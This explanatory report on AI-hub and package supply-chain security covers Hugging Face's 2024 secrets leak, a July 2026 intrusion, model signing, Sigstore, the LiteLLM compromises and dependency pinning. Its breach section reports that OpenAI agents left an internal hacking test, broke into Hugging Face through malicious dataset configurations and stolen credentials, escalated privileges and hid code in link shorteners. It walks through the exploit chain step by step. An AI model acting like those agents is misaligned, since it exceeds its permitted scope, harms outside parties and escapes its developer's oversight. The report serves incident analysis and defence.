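Hugging Face promised to keep investigating but appears never to have published what the outside specialists found. It gave more detail about the breach of July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains how the intruders got in that time, but doesn't mention the 2024 leak.

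The absence of known victims is only weak evidence that no secrets were misused. Someone who uses a stolen OpenAI key looks like an ordinary customer until the owner notices the bill. Even then, the owner may have stored the same key in several places, and would struggle to trace the theft to Hugging Face without knowing which Spaces the intruder reached.

### Wiz's research on isolation

Some news reports mentioned the incident alongside earlier research in which Wiz tested whether Hugging Face kept customers' programs separate on shared systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft* gives the research's publication date as 4 April 2024.

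Wiz's researchers began with the Inference API, a service that runs models for people to try on the site. They uploaded a copy of the language model GPT-2 with a pickle file that opened a reverse shell. When they sent the model a question, their code ran on Hugging Face's systems. They then obtained credentials from the cloud's metadata service and used them to act as one of the machines in a Kubernetes cluster. This let them read credentials stored in the cluster, which could have given an attacker access to other customers' models. Kubernetes also calls such credentials "secrets", but Wiz found these in the Inference API, not in Spaces.

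Wiz then tested Spaces with a Dockerfile that ran the researchers' commands. They found the running application well isolated, but during the build the machine connected to an internal registry, a store of finished images, that also served other customers. Wiz could download and overwrite every image available there.

An attacker with that access could have replaced another customer's application with an altered copy. Since a running application receives its secrets, the altered copy could presumably have read them, although Wiz doesn't report trying this.

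When Wiz published its findings, Hugging Face announced that it had resolved all the issues related to the attack. Wiz said that specialists were still checking the fixes through a penetration test, an attempt to break into the system. The intrusion into Spaces came less than two months later, but nobody has published evidence that the two were connected. The intruder could have used a different flaw or stolen an employee's password.

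### What Hugging Face changed

Hugging Face announced several security improvements when it disclosed the incident. It didn't explain how the intruder got in, so outsiders can't judge whether these changes would have stopped the attack, but each addresses a recognisable weakness.

Hugging Face removed organisation tokens, which weren't tied to any one person. It said this would make activity easier to trace and audit. If several employees share one token, a record of its use doesn't show which of them used it, or whether a thief did.

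Organisation tokens were convenient, however. In the forum thread *Organization API token deprecation*, frisokingma asked what would happen to a company's applications if they relied on an employee's personal token and that employee left. A Hugging Face employee suggested creating a separate user account for the applications, and said that Hugging Face would remove organisation tokens only after it had introduced tokens with narrower permissions. After the incident, another user asked whether Hugging Face had cancelled the old tokens or turned them into personal ones, which the organisation could not see.

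A fuller replacement arrived in June 2026, when, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), organisations on the Enterprise plan gained service accounts. These accounts belong to the organisation and accept only fine-grained tokens, so an application can keep running when an employee leaves, and administrators can limit its token to the permissions it needs.

Hugging Face also introduced a key management service for Spaces secrets. Such a service keeps encryption keys apart from the data they protect and controls which programs may use them. An intruder who copies only the stored secrets can't read them. The protection fails if the intruder controls a program allowed to decrypt the secrets or gets into the running application, which uses them in readable form. Hugging Face didn't describe how it had stored secrets before, so it is unclear how much this change improved security.

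Hugging Face also worked to find more leaked tokens and cancel them without waiting for their owners to act. Lanyado had called for this after Lasso's study. It helps most when a token appears somewhere Hugging Face can search, such as public code. The search can't detect a token that a thief takes from a Space and keeps private.

By the time of the announcement, new Hugging Face tokens were fine-grained by default. This limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, however it was stolen, but it does not protect an OpenAI key or database password stored in the same Space. Those credentials need limits set by the services that issued them.

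### Have the old tokens gone?

In the same announcement, Hugging Face said it planned to deprecate the "classic" read and write tokens completely "in the near future", once fine-grained tokens could do everything the classic ones could.

Hugging Face had not retired the old tokens by August 2026, more than two years later, when its documentation still listed both kinds. Hugging Face's *Changelog* announces that users can sign in with a fingerprint or security key, but the nearby entries don't mention retiring the old tokens.

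Hugging Face has moved towards fine-grained tokens in smaller steps. It recommends using only these tokens for applications in regular use. Version 1.0 of its Python library no longer has a "write permission" setting, which the company considers irrelevant now that it recommends fine-grained tokens. In July 2026 it also introduced ready-made sets of permissions, which make these tokens easier to create.

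Hugging Face hasn't publicly explained the delay. One likely reason is that withdrawing the old tokens would break every script that still uses one. The old tokens are also easier to understand. In the forum thread *What boxes to check to access hugging face tokens*, a user didn't know which permissions to select, and the reply began, "When you're not sure, use Read token."

Organisations on a Team or Enterprise plan can refuse the old tokens themselves without waiting for Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, their administrators can also require approval for each fine-grained token a member creates, and look for tokens that are unused, have overly broad permissions or haven't been replaced for a long time. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can permanently block a member's token from the organisation's repositories, but the token still works elsewhere until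 someone cancels it.

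## What did the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face reach?

The July 2026 breach is much better documented than the 2024 leak of Spaces secrets. The intruders were OpenAI models running as agents, programs that choose and carry out their own actions. They had left an internal test of hacking skill and were looking for the test's answers. Within about two days of publishing a malicious dataset, they had write access to some of Hugging Face's source code. Hugging Face found that the agents had read five datasets but had not altered any public model, Space or package.

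Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Eleven days later it published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). OpenAI published a technical report based on its own records on 26 August. The two companies agree on most, but not all, of what happened.

### How a dataset ran code on the hub's machines

When someone publishes a dataset, Hugging Face runs programs called workers to process it, for instance to show its first rows on the site. The uploader can include a configuration that specifies where the data is and how to read it. If the developer with the customer complaints had split the table into three files, the configuration could list all three. This lets the site handle datasets arranged in very different ways, but it also means that the workers follow instructions from strangers.

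On 11 July, the agents published a dataset that listed a file on the worker itself as the source of its data. The worker opened the file and returned its contents as if they were rows of the dataset. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an account by the technology company noze, Hugging Face checked the web addresses that a dataset could refer to but not local file paths. The agents ran none of their own code on the worker at this stage, but they obtained its source code and its environment variables, which held secrets and tokens.

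Later that day, the attackers ran their own commands on a worker. They put a template in a configuration field meant for a number, and the worker evaluated it. The template was written in Jinja2, like most chat templates. The transformers library processes chat templates in a sandbox, but the workers didn't use one, so the template could run any Python code.

Hugging Face's first notice described both routes as ways of running code. The security company Elastic notes that the timeline corrected this to one route that ran code and one that only revealed files. Neither required a loader script, so banning such scripts would not have been enough to stop the attack.

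### From one worker to the source code

Running code on a worker gave the agents little control over the rest of Hugging Face. They got further by collecting credentials, each of which opened another system:

| Credential | Where the agents found it | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 users' Hugging Face credentials | a public dataset | write access to the site |
| a worker's own secrets | the worker's environment variables | protected data in the dataset service |
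| temporary cloud credentials | the cloud's metadata service | the rights of the machine the worker ran on |
| a credential shared between clusters | a secret that a worker's account could read | administrator rights inside Kubernetes |
| a key for signing identity tokens | secrets stored in a cluster | new tokens that Hugging Face's systems accepted |
| a key to the company's private network | a compromised machine | a network of 181 devices |
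| credentials for a GitHub application | secrets collected along the way | write access to source code |

The credential shared between clusters did the most to widen the breach. A setup error had placed its account in a group with full administrator rights, so the stolen credential worked across several clusters. OpenAI's summary describes narrower access, listing administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and a highly privileged program started in another. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 workers and went from a single worker to controlling machines in several clusters in less than 13 hours.

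The signing key put even users who had leaked nothing at risk, because the agents could use it to make new tokens. They made one and used it to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. Careful storage and narrow permissions protect the tokens that a user creates, but they can't stop an intruder who can make new ones. Only Hugging Face could end this access, by replacing the key.

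### What the agents took

According to the timeline summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of hacking ability. The only customer records they read were operational data about searches on the dataset server.

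According to noze, the agents also read the dataset service's internal database but never wrote to it, and network traffic records rule out bulk copying. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a lack of bulk copying in the logs doesn't mean that no data left. OpenAI's report supports the warning. It lists four private code repositories that the agents downloaded, a 16-megabyte CyberGym archive and rows from private datasets. The archive and the 731-megabyte file, also from CyberGym, probably belong to the five datasets, but the repositories are a separate loss. Private code can help a later attacker look for weaknesses even after passwords have been replaced.

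The agents also searched Hugging Face's internal Slack, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation that outside researchers published on 25 September. The researchers believe the agents were looking for information about their test.

Hugging Face's finding that no public datasets were affected refers to its users' datasets. The agents did upload their own datasets to the public site, and they used public datasets to exchange commands and store stolen data.

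The damage was small partly because the agents weren't trying to cause any. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, as saying that the agents made every destructive cloud request in a test mode, which simulates an action without performing it. A criminal with the same credentials might have deleted systems or tried to infect users. The harm done in July is therefore a poor guide to how well Hugging Face's defences would have limited such an attack.

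### What matching digests can establish

On 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended, Hugging Face said it had verified that its published packages and container images were clean. According to noze's account of the timeline, they also match their expected digests. For the models, datasets and Spaces on its site, the company said only that it had found no evidence of tampering.

If the agents couldn't alter the list of expected digests, a match is strong evidence that the files now available are the ones Hugging Face published. noze doesn't report where the list came from, and the agents had administrator rights in parts of the company. Outsiders who recorded the digests of Hugging Face's libraries before 9 July can repeat part of the check by comparing them with those of the files on PyPI today. Some companies' installers do this automatically and reject changed files, so a replaced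 package would probably have caused complaints.

Matching digests are reassuring only if the source code was also clean, because they can't reveal harmful code that entered a package before it was built. If an agent had changed one line of a library's source code on 12 July and the build pipeline had produced a release from it the next day, Hugging Face would have recorded the harmful package's digest as the expected one, so the digests would still have matched. Ultralytics's own pipeline produced two of its infected releases in a similar way.

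According to noze, Hugging Face's review confirmed that the agents had write access but found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to automated workflows. OpenAI, however, says that on 13 July the agents modified a private source repository, opened a draft pull request and triggered the repository's pipeline, which then contacted an outside address. The pull request ended without a merge, release or deployment, and the branch no longer exists.

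If OpenAI's account is correct, "no unauthorised commits" can't be literally true. noze's own summary mentions that the agents opened a pull request, which needs a branch with a change on it. The two accounts are consistent if Hugging Face meant that no unauthorised change remained or reached the code it ships.

The pipeline run also matters because the LiteLLM attack began with credentials stolen from a build pipeline. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) says the agents designed their pull requests to collect more credentials this way, and that Hugging Face's rules on what may run blocked the attempts. If OpenAI is right about the outside contact, the rules didn't block everything, but neither company reports that the agents obtained a credential for publishing packages.

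### Has anyone outside confirmed it?

No independent forensic report existed when noze reviewed the timeline. Hugging Face had hired outside specialists, but the published findings were its own. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written after the first announcements, advised readers to treat OpenAI's account sceptically until someone corroborated it, because OpenAI might benefit from advertising its models' capabilities.

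OpenAI's later report partly corroborates Hugging Face's account. It draws on separate records of what the agents did and also describes no change that reached users. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. But records of the agents' commands can't replace an inspection of Hugging Face's packages, and OpenAI has reasons to want the damage to look small.

Two other investigations dealt mainly with the agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers work by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, whose staff spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

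*Swarm traces* draws on public evidence instead. The agents had hidden pieces of their programs in links on a link-shortening site, and the researchers reassembled more than 80,000 programs and messages from them. Hugging Face confirmed that these matched the findings of its own investigation. The match supports Hugging Face's account of the attack, since neither company controlled the links.

Before this discovery, Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link shorteners but didn't know about this list. The list contained some of the company's keys and had been public for more than two months. Hugging Face had revoked those keys in July, so by September they no longer worked.

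None of these investigations was an independent check of the packages and images. The evidence that they are clean still comes mainly from Hugging Face's own review, although OpenAI's records and the apparent lack of user complaints are consistent with that conclusion.

### What write access could have meant for users

Published accounts describe write access to Hugging Face's internal or private repositories. They don't establish whether the same credentials also allowed changes to its public libraries, such as transformers and diffusers. If so, an attacker could have reached far more people through those libraries than through any single model.

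The attacker would have needed to get a change past any review by Hugging Face's developers and into the code that the company releases, then wait for a release or start one. The pipeline would have built the package and published it under its usual name. Anyone who installed it would have run the attacker's code with their own permissions, even if they used only safetensors files and refused remote code. Those protections are part of the libraries, so a harmful release could have removed them.

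Such a release could also have stolen Hugging Face tokens from the machines it reached, since developers use these libraries to log in and upload models. Some of those tokens would have had write access to popular repositories, which the attacker could then have altered.

Download figures allow a rough estimate of how many downloads a malicious transformers release would get. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of one range of transformers versions in 187 days, or 1.24 million a day. The malicious LiteLLM releases were available for 2 hours 32 minutes, and at that daily rate transformers would get about 131,000 downloads in the same time. If 40 to 50% of installations took the newest version, as PyPI estimated for LiteLLM, the malicious release would account for roughly 50,000 to 65,000 of those downloads. Many would be repeat downloads by automated systems, so far fewer organisations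 would be affected.

### Repairs and advice

Hugging Face closed both routes through the dataset workers and stopped evaluating templates in dataset configurations. It also blocked all its workloads from reaching the cloud's metadata service, which makes it harder for an intruder on one worker to take over the underlying machine. Each cluster now has its own credentials instead of sharing one with the others. ZenML reports that Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised clusters from scratch and replaced tokens, database passwords and signing keys, including those for clusters the agents hadn't entered.

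The company also changed its alerts. Its security systems had detected the intrusion but hadn't rated it serious enough to call in staff, which delayed the response. Hugging Face says a serious alert now reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. It called this a precaution, and it hasn't reported that the agents copied users' tokens in bulk from its storage. The advice was most urgent for people who had already exposed a token publicly, such as the owners of the 14 credentials the agents found in a dataset.

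### Who is responsible?

Hugging Face had reported the breach to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI's models were involved. OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left on another service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the breach. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role the next day.

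The agents both collected users' credentials and exploited the dataset workers, according to OpenAI's August report. OpenAI and Hugging Face had at first seemed to disagree about how the agents got in. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI spoke of stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset.

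Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". When The Record published its article, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Schneier, a security expert, asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the main US law against computer intrusion. He compared the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and led to its author's conviction. A reader of his blog replied that prosecutors had proved intent in that case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness.

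## What do signatures and build records prove about a model or a package?

Hugging Face's check after the July breach relied on a list of expected digests, and outsiders had to trust that list. A signature lets them check who approved such a list. The signer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it but can't make a new one.

### From many files to one signature

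A large language model can fill dozens of files and hundreds of gigabytes. To sign it, a tool first computes a digest of every file. It then records each file's path and digest in a list called a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The publisher signs the manifest once.

Suppose the complaint sorter consists of two weights files, a settings file, a tokenizer file and a chat template. Its manifest lists a 64-character digest for each of the five files, so it takes up less than a kilobyte however large the weights are. If an attacker changes one number in the weights, that file's digest no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker also updates the digest in the manifest, the signature no longer matches. A tool that compares the whole folder with the manifest would also detect an extra Python file, because the manifest doesn't list it.

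The standard format for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). It works with any type of model file. The signature goes in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage the model.

OMS lets publishers sign with an ordinary key, a certificate or a service called Sigstore. If the publisher uses an ordinary key, the downloader still has to get the public key from a reliable source. This is the same problem as with a digest, but it arises once per publisher instead of once per file.

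The downloader also has to know whose signature to expect. In the example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user specifies both the signer's identity and the service that confirms it. Without these, the check would show only that somebody had signed the model, and that could be an attacker.

### Signing without a key to look after

Developers have a poor record of looking after signing keys. Nesbitt (2026), in *signing is for the bad days*, describes public key servers full of expired keys from projects that gave up. PyPI stopped accepting signatures made with PGP, an older signing system, in May 2023. Nesbitt writes that by then almost nobody could verify the signatures it had.

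Sigstore avoids the problem by using each key only once. If the company's build pipeline on GitHub signs the complaint sorter, the process goes like this:

1. The pipeline creates a new private key and its matching public key.
2. GitHub gives the pipeline an identity token, a short-lived statement of which repository and which workflow (a script of pipeline steps) is running.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity for ten minutes.
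4. The pipeline signs the manifest and enters the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.
5. The pipeline throws the private key away.

A person can sign in the same way by logging in with, for example, a Google account.

The certificate will have expired by the time someone downloads the model a month later, so they need evidence that the pipeline signed the model during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. This evidence can be the entry in Rekor or a timestamp from a separate service. The full check covers the digests, the signature, the identity in the certificate and the time of signing.

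This arrangement leaves attackers little to steal, because the repository's settings name the identity that will sign but contain no secret. According to Nesbitt, an attacker who wants the identity token has to run code inside the pipeline during the few minutes the token exists.

A flaw that became public in December 2026 broke the ten-minute limit. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains that it involved Ed25519, one of the signature schemes that Sigstore accepts. To check an Ed25519 signature, a program tests whether

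S·B = R + h·A

where A is the public key, R and S make up the signature, B is a fixed point on a mathematical curve, and h is a number computed partly from the message. Sigstore accepted a public key that behaves like zero on this curve. The term h·A, the only one that depends on the message, then disappears, so a single signature is valid for every message.

An attacker with one stolen identity token could get a certificate for a key that produced the same signature for different files, and a timestamp for that signature. The old timestamp would then also be valid for files the attacker made much later. The security company Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day.

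### What a build record adds

A signature shows who approved a file but not how the file was made. An attestation is a signed statement that can describe some of that history. The best-known scheme for build records is SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. Its records identify the system that built the file, the build instructions and settings, and the digests of the file's dependencies, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

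PyPI uses a simpler statement, which Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, distinguishes from SLSA's:

| Evidence | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plain signature | the key or identity that approved the file | where the file came from |
| PyPI's publish attestation | the pipeline that uploaded the file | what went into the build |
| SLSA build record | the source repository, commit and workflow behind the file | whether the source and the build tools were clean |

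SLSA's levels describe how far a reader can rely on a build record. An early version had four levels, and *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) still uses that version. Its level 1 required a basic build record, and its level 4 required a tightly sealed build and review by two people. Version 1.0, from 2023, has three build levels. At level 1 a record exists, and at level 2 a hosted build service produces and signs it. At level 3 the service must also keep builds from interfering with one another, which would rule out a poisoned cache like the one that infected Ultralytics.

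Most of these records use the in-toto format, which can also cover a whole chain of steps. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps, who may perform each one, and which files each step may take from the one before. The person or system performing each step signs a record of the digests of that step's inputs and outputs. A checker can follow these digests from the source code to the finished package and look for any that don't match.

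Nesbitt gives the example of xz, a widely used compression tool. A malicious maintainer put a backdoor in the release archive but not in the public source code. The release would have failed a rule that the packaging step may use only files from the tagged source, because the archive contained files that the source didn't. The paper that introduced in-toto examined thirty real compromises, and by Nesbitt's account in-toto would have caught almost all of them. That assumes each project had written a good plan beforehand and somebody checked the records against it.

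### Trusted Publishing

The attackers who compromised LiteLLM in March 2026 used a stored PyPI token. Trusted Publishing, which PyPI introduced in April 2023, removes the need to store one. A maintainer tells PyPI once which repository and workflow may publish a package. At each release, the pipeline presents an identity token like the one in Sigstore's second step. PyPI compares it with the maintainer's settings and, if they match, issues a short-lived upload token.

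The identity token proves to PyPI which pipeline is publishing, but PyPI can't pass the token on to users, as Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) points out. The pipeline therefore also uses its identity to get a Sigstore certificate and sign a statement that anyone can check. The standard GitHub tool for uploading to PyPI has done this by default since late 2024.

Trusted Publishing uses a workflow's identity as the credential for publishing, so an attacker who controls the workflow can publish packages. In the Shai-Hulud attacks and a wave of attacks on TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, malicious code read the identity token from the pipeline's memory and used it to upload packages.

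A registry can also connect a package to the wrong repository. npm's version of Trusted Publishing identified repositories by name instead of by a permanent number, so anyone who registered an abandoned repository name on GitHub could publish to any package still linked to that name. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that more than 1,500 packages were open to this. The same weakness lets strangers take over abandoned model names on Hugging Face. According to Nesbitt, npm now cancels any Trusted Publishing setting that nobody has validated within 48 hours.

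### Who signs, and who checks?

Signed models used to be very rare on Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. Only two verified organisations had a repository with signed commits. Signatures were also hard to check independently because Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) therefore had to rely on the site's own label for whether a signature was valid.

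Both studies are old and cover signed commits, a method that predates OMS. There seems to be no newer count, so the share of popular models with a signature in late 2026 is unknown.

Nvidia, which helped develop OMS, is the clearest adopter among large publishers. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that Nvidia signs all the models it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue. HiddenLayer, which also helped develop the standard, reports that Google's hub Kaggle is adopting it too. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it will also own a hub that is much larger than NGC and where signatures have been rare.

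The figures for Python packages are better but still low. When PyPI announced attestations in November 2024, 20 of the 360 most downloaded packages (5.6%) had them, according to *PyPI now supports digital attestations*. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that more than 50,000 projects used Trusted Publishing by May 2026. That is about 5% of the 941,507 projects on PyPI in November. Users probably encounter such packages more often than this percentage suggests, because many PyPI projects are no longer active.

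Part of the reason may be that build records are hard to set up. Nesbitt mentions a study of 1,523 discussions about SLSA on GitHub, which identified complicated implementation and unclear communication as the main obstacles. Adoption tends to rise when tools generate the records automatically. npm, for example, has done this by default since July 2025 for packages published through its version of Trusted Publishing.

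A signature protects users only if someone checks it, and few tools check by default. When PyPI launched attestations, Trail of Bits, whose engineers worked on them, noted that installers didn't yet verify them. In 2026, the Python Software Foundation still described such checks as a plan. RubyGems, the package index for Ruby, has an older signing system, but its installer checks signatures only if the user asks.

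Models are in much the same position. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) examined how companies deliver models to the machines that run them, and found that checking signatures during delivery was still a manual task. Red Hat sells software that automates this check on Kubernetes. It adds a step that checks the model's signature before an application starts, but only for applications that an administrator has labeled.

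### A valid signature on malware

Attackers who control a release pipeline can use it to sign malicious code, as LiteLLM's second compromise of 2026 showed. After the March attack, the project moved its releases to a separate repository and began using Trusted Publishing, according to the Korean account *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026). On 21 October, the new pipeline built, signed and published a version that stole credentials. Jensen and Wang (2026) write in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that their release pipeline published a compromised package.

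The attack began with a mistake in May, when somebody at LiteLLM put the master key to an internal tool in a public repository. The company removed the file and noted that it had to cancel the key, but didn't. On 10 October an attacker used the key to get a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's organisation, and then the tokens of two engineers.

The release repository's strict rules initially blocked the attacker, who proposed a change that would make the pipeline fetch its code from a different repository but couldn't get the required approval. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the rules off. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the different repository's name as "Berri-AI/litellm". The real one is "BerriAI/litellm", without the hyphen.

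A release normally also needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. That same week, the company had relaxed this rule so it could publish fixes faster, which let any engineer approve a release that another had started. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Jensen and Wang add that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

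PyPI blocked the package after an hour and 44 minutes. By then users had downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to a count by Wiz reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). A user who had checked the signature would presumably have seen the right project and pipeline.

Comparing the package with its public source code revealed the attack on LiteLLM. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared the digests of files in the PyPI source archive with those in LiteLLM's public commits. The archive didn't match the commit the release was supposed to come from. It was closest to a later commit, but five files differed, and one of them had an extra line, found in no public commit, that added the malicious folder to the finished package.

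An automatic rule that a package must match its source exactly would therefore have blocked this release. But it would also have blocked LiteLLM's legitimate releases, which contain the same changes in the other four files. To use such a rule, the project would first have had to declare those routine changes, as an in-toto plan allows.

### Files that a signature doesn't cover

A valid signature doesn't make a stranger trustworthy. Mir2k, the account behind the larger campaign that Düzgün found, could have signed both of its harmful GGUF files, and the signatures would have correctly shown that Mir2k released them.

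A signature covers only the files on the signed list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a publisher signs the weights but not the templates and settings files. Signing the complete set and checking it whenever the model runs would prevent that attack. According to the paper, publishers on open hubs rarely do this, because they treat templates and settings as parts that users may edit.

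A developer's signature on a model doesn't cover the compressed GGUF copies that volunteers publish, because compression changes the weights and therefore the digest. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* calls this a "verifiability gap". The volunteer can sign the copy, but that shows only who made it. If the conversion gives the same result every time, a third party could repeat it from the signed original and compare digests, though that takes a machine able to handle the full-size model.

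A Sigstore signature also doesn't show which site delivered a file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* points out that a package uploaded to two indexes has the same signature on both. The fake torchtriton package in 2022 came from a different index than PyTorch's developers intended. Sigstore's log wouldn't have recorded that the package came from the wrong index, but an installer that required a signature tied to PyTorch's identity would have rejected it.

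### What investigators learned from the records

Supporters of signing answer that much of its value comes after an attack, and Ultralytics is their main example. Only the first two infected releases had attestations, which helped investigators tell the poisoned build from the later uploads made with an old token. Martin-Jones writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that these records let responders audit the attack while it was still going on.

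Nesbitt, who argues for wider use of signing, concedes that learning how an attacker got in is not as good as preventing the bad releases. All four infected versions of Ultralytics reached users. But investigators who know this can fix the right weakness, and in this case there were two to fix.

A missing attestation could also have warned users if their tools had checked for it. Python's standard lock file, `pylock.toml`, can record attestations along with the exact versions a project uses. Brett Cannon, one of Python's developers, argues in *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* that this would have exposed the direct uploads to LiteLLM in March. If LiteLLM had been using Trusted Publishing, its users' lock files would have listed an attestation for the old version and none for the new one. This comparison would probably not have helped in October, when the usual pipeline published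 the malware.

Another advantage of a public log over a company's own records is that intruders can't erase it. In October, the attacker deleted the records of LiteLLM's release runs from GitHub within 15 minutes of publishing, but an entry in Rekor would have survived. Maintainers can also search the log for signatures they didn't make, and a monitoring service can raise an alarm when an unfamiliar identity signs a well-known package.

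Kalu and Davis (2025) argue in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* that signing is important because packages and models often pass from one system to another. Good security at Hugging Face protects a model while it is there, but not after a company such as Ant Group copies it to an internal hub. A signature can travel with the copy, so an employee there can still check whether it came from the original publisher.

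A publisher can revoke an ordinary signing key by announcing that it is no longer valid, but this also casts doubt on every good file the key signed. Sigstore has no lasting key to revoke. If a pipeline has signed malware, defenders can block the digests of the bad files, or use the dates in the log to reject signatures the pipeline made during the intrusion. For LiteLLM, a cautious company could have rejected everything signed from 10 October, when the attacker first got in, until the project had replaced its credentials.

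Blocking a file works only if users' machines receive the updated list of files. An attacker who controls a package index could keep offering an old list that still includes the bad version. The Update Framework (TUF) is designed to prevent this. It gives each list of current files an expiry date and a higher number than the last, so an installer can recognise one that is out of date. The keys that approve new files stay offline. The one key that must be online can only confirm that the latest list is still current, so an intruder who steals it can't add a package or bring back a withdrawn one.

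## Which practices would have stopped the known attacks?

LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the project's malicious release of October 2026, so the valid signature didn't protect users. Users who had pinned an earlier version didn't receive the release. Pinning is one of several ordinary practices that can block such attacks, but each has drawbacks, which helps explain why many teams don't use them.

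### Pinning packages and models

A team pins its libraries with a lock file, which lists the exact version and digest of every package, including the dependencies of dependencies. The installer fetches those versions and rejects any file whose digest differs. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` doesn't produce such a file, because it records only names and versions.

The digest matters because a version can gain new files. Until July 2026, anyone with a project's upload token could add a file to a release that was years old, and a person who had pinned only the version number might have received it. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to its developer Seth Larson, quoted in Willison (2026). Larson knew of no attack that had used this gap.

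To pin a model to a fixed version, the developer passes a commit ID to the loading function. The ID depends on the commit's contents, so an attacker who takes over the repository can't make the same ID load different files. The attacker can, however, point an existing tag at different files, as happened in the Trivy attack of March 2026.

The LiteLLM attack of the same month roughly shows how much pinning helps. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of installations fetched the newest version, so at least half got an older one, presumably in most cases because somebody had pinned or limited the version.

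The main objection is that pinning keeps out security fixes as well as attacks. Many users were still installing vulnerable versions of transformers months after Hugging Face had fixed the kernel flaw. Tools such as GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies, can flag releases that fix known flaws. But the transformers fix initially had no public vulnerability record, so it looked much like any other release. A team that pins therefore also has to install ordinary updates regularly.

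He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) raise a different objection in *Pinning Is Futile*, based on data from npm. They simulated how projects' dependencies would change over 12 months, with and without pinning. Pinning only the libraries a developer had chosen directly did little, because most dependencies are indirect. They estimate from a fitted model that, in a project with 50 dependencies, it reduces the number that can change without notice by about 17%. The benefit disappears at 498 dependencies, and beyond that pinning makes things worse.

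The reversal comes from how npm handles version conflicts. If a library needs a different version from the pinned one, npm installs both, and the second copy can bring in further dependencies. Python's installers allow only one version of each library, so He and colleagues expect a small benefit there but no reversal.

Despite their title, He and colleagues recommend lock files for applications, because these also pin the versions of indirect dependencies. About 44% of the GitHub repositories in their sample had a lock file. However, a library on npm can't pass its lock file on to the projects that use it. In another simulation, pinning and reviewing the direct dependencies of 100 well-chosen packages cut the average reach of an attack by 30%. The cut was 76% if those packages could also pass on pins for their indirect dependencies. Both figures are best cases, because the simulated reviewers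 worked instantly and never missed an attack.

### Waiting before taking a new release

A team can also configure its installer to ignore releases younger than a set age, which developers call a dependency cooldown. With a three-day wait, someone who installs a library on Friday gets the newest version that was public on Tuesday. If an attacker publishes a harmful version on Thursday and the index removes it that evening, the installer never installs it.

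All three major Python installers, pip, uv and Poetry, now offer this setting, according to Nesbitt's *Package managers need to cool down* (2026). Across programming languages, the tools that support it use at least fourteen names for it, which makes it tedious to set up in a project that uses several languages. Dependabot has waited three days by default since July 2026, as announced in GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

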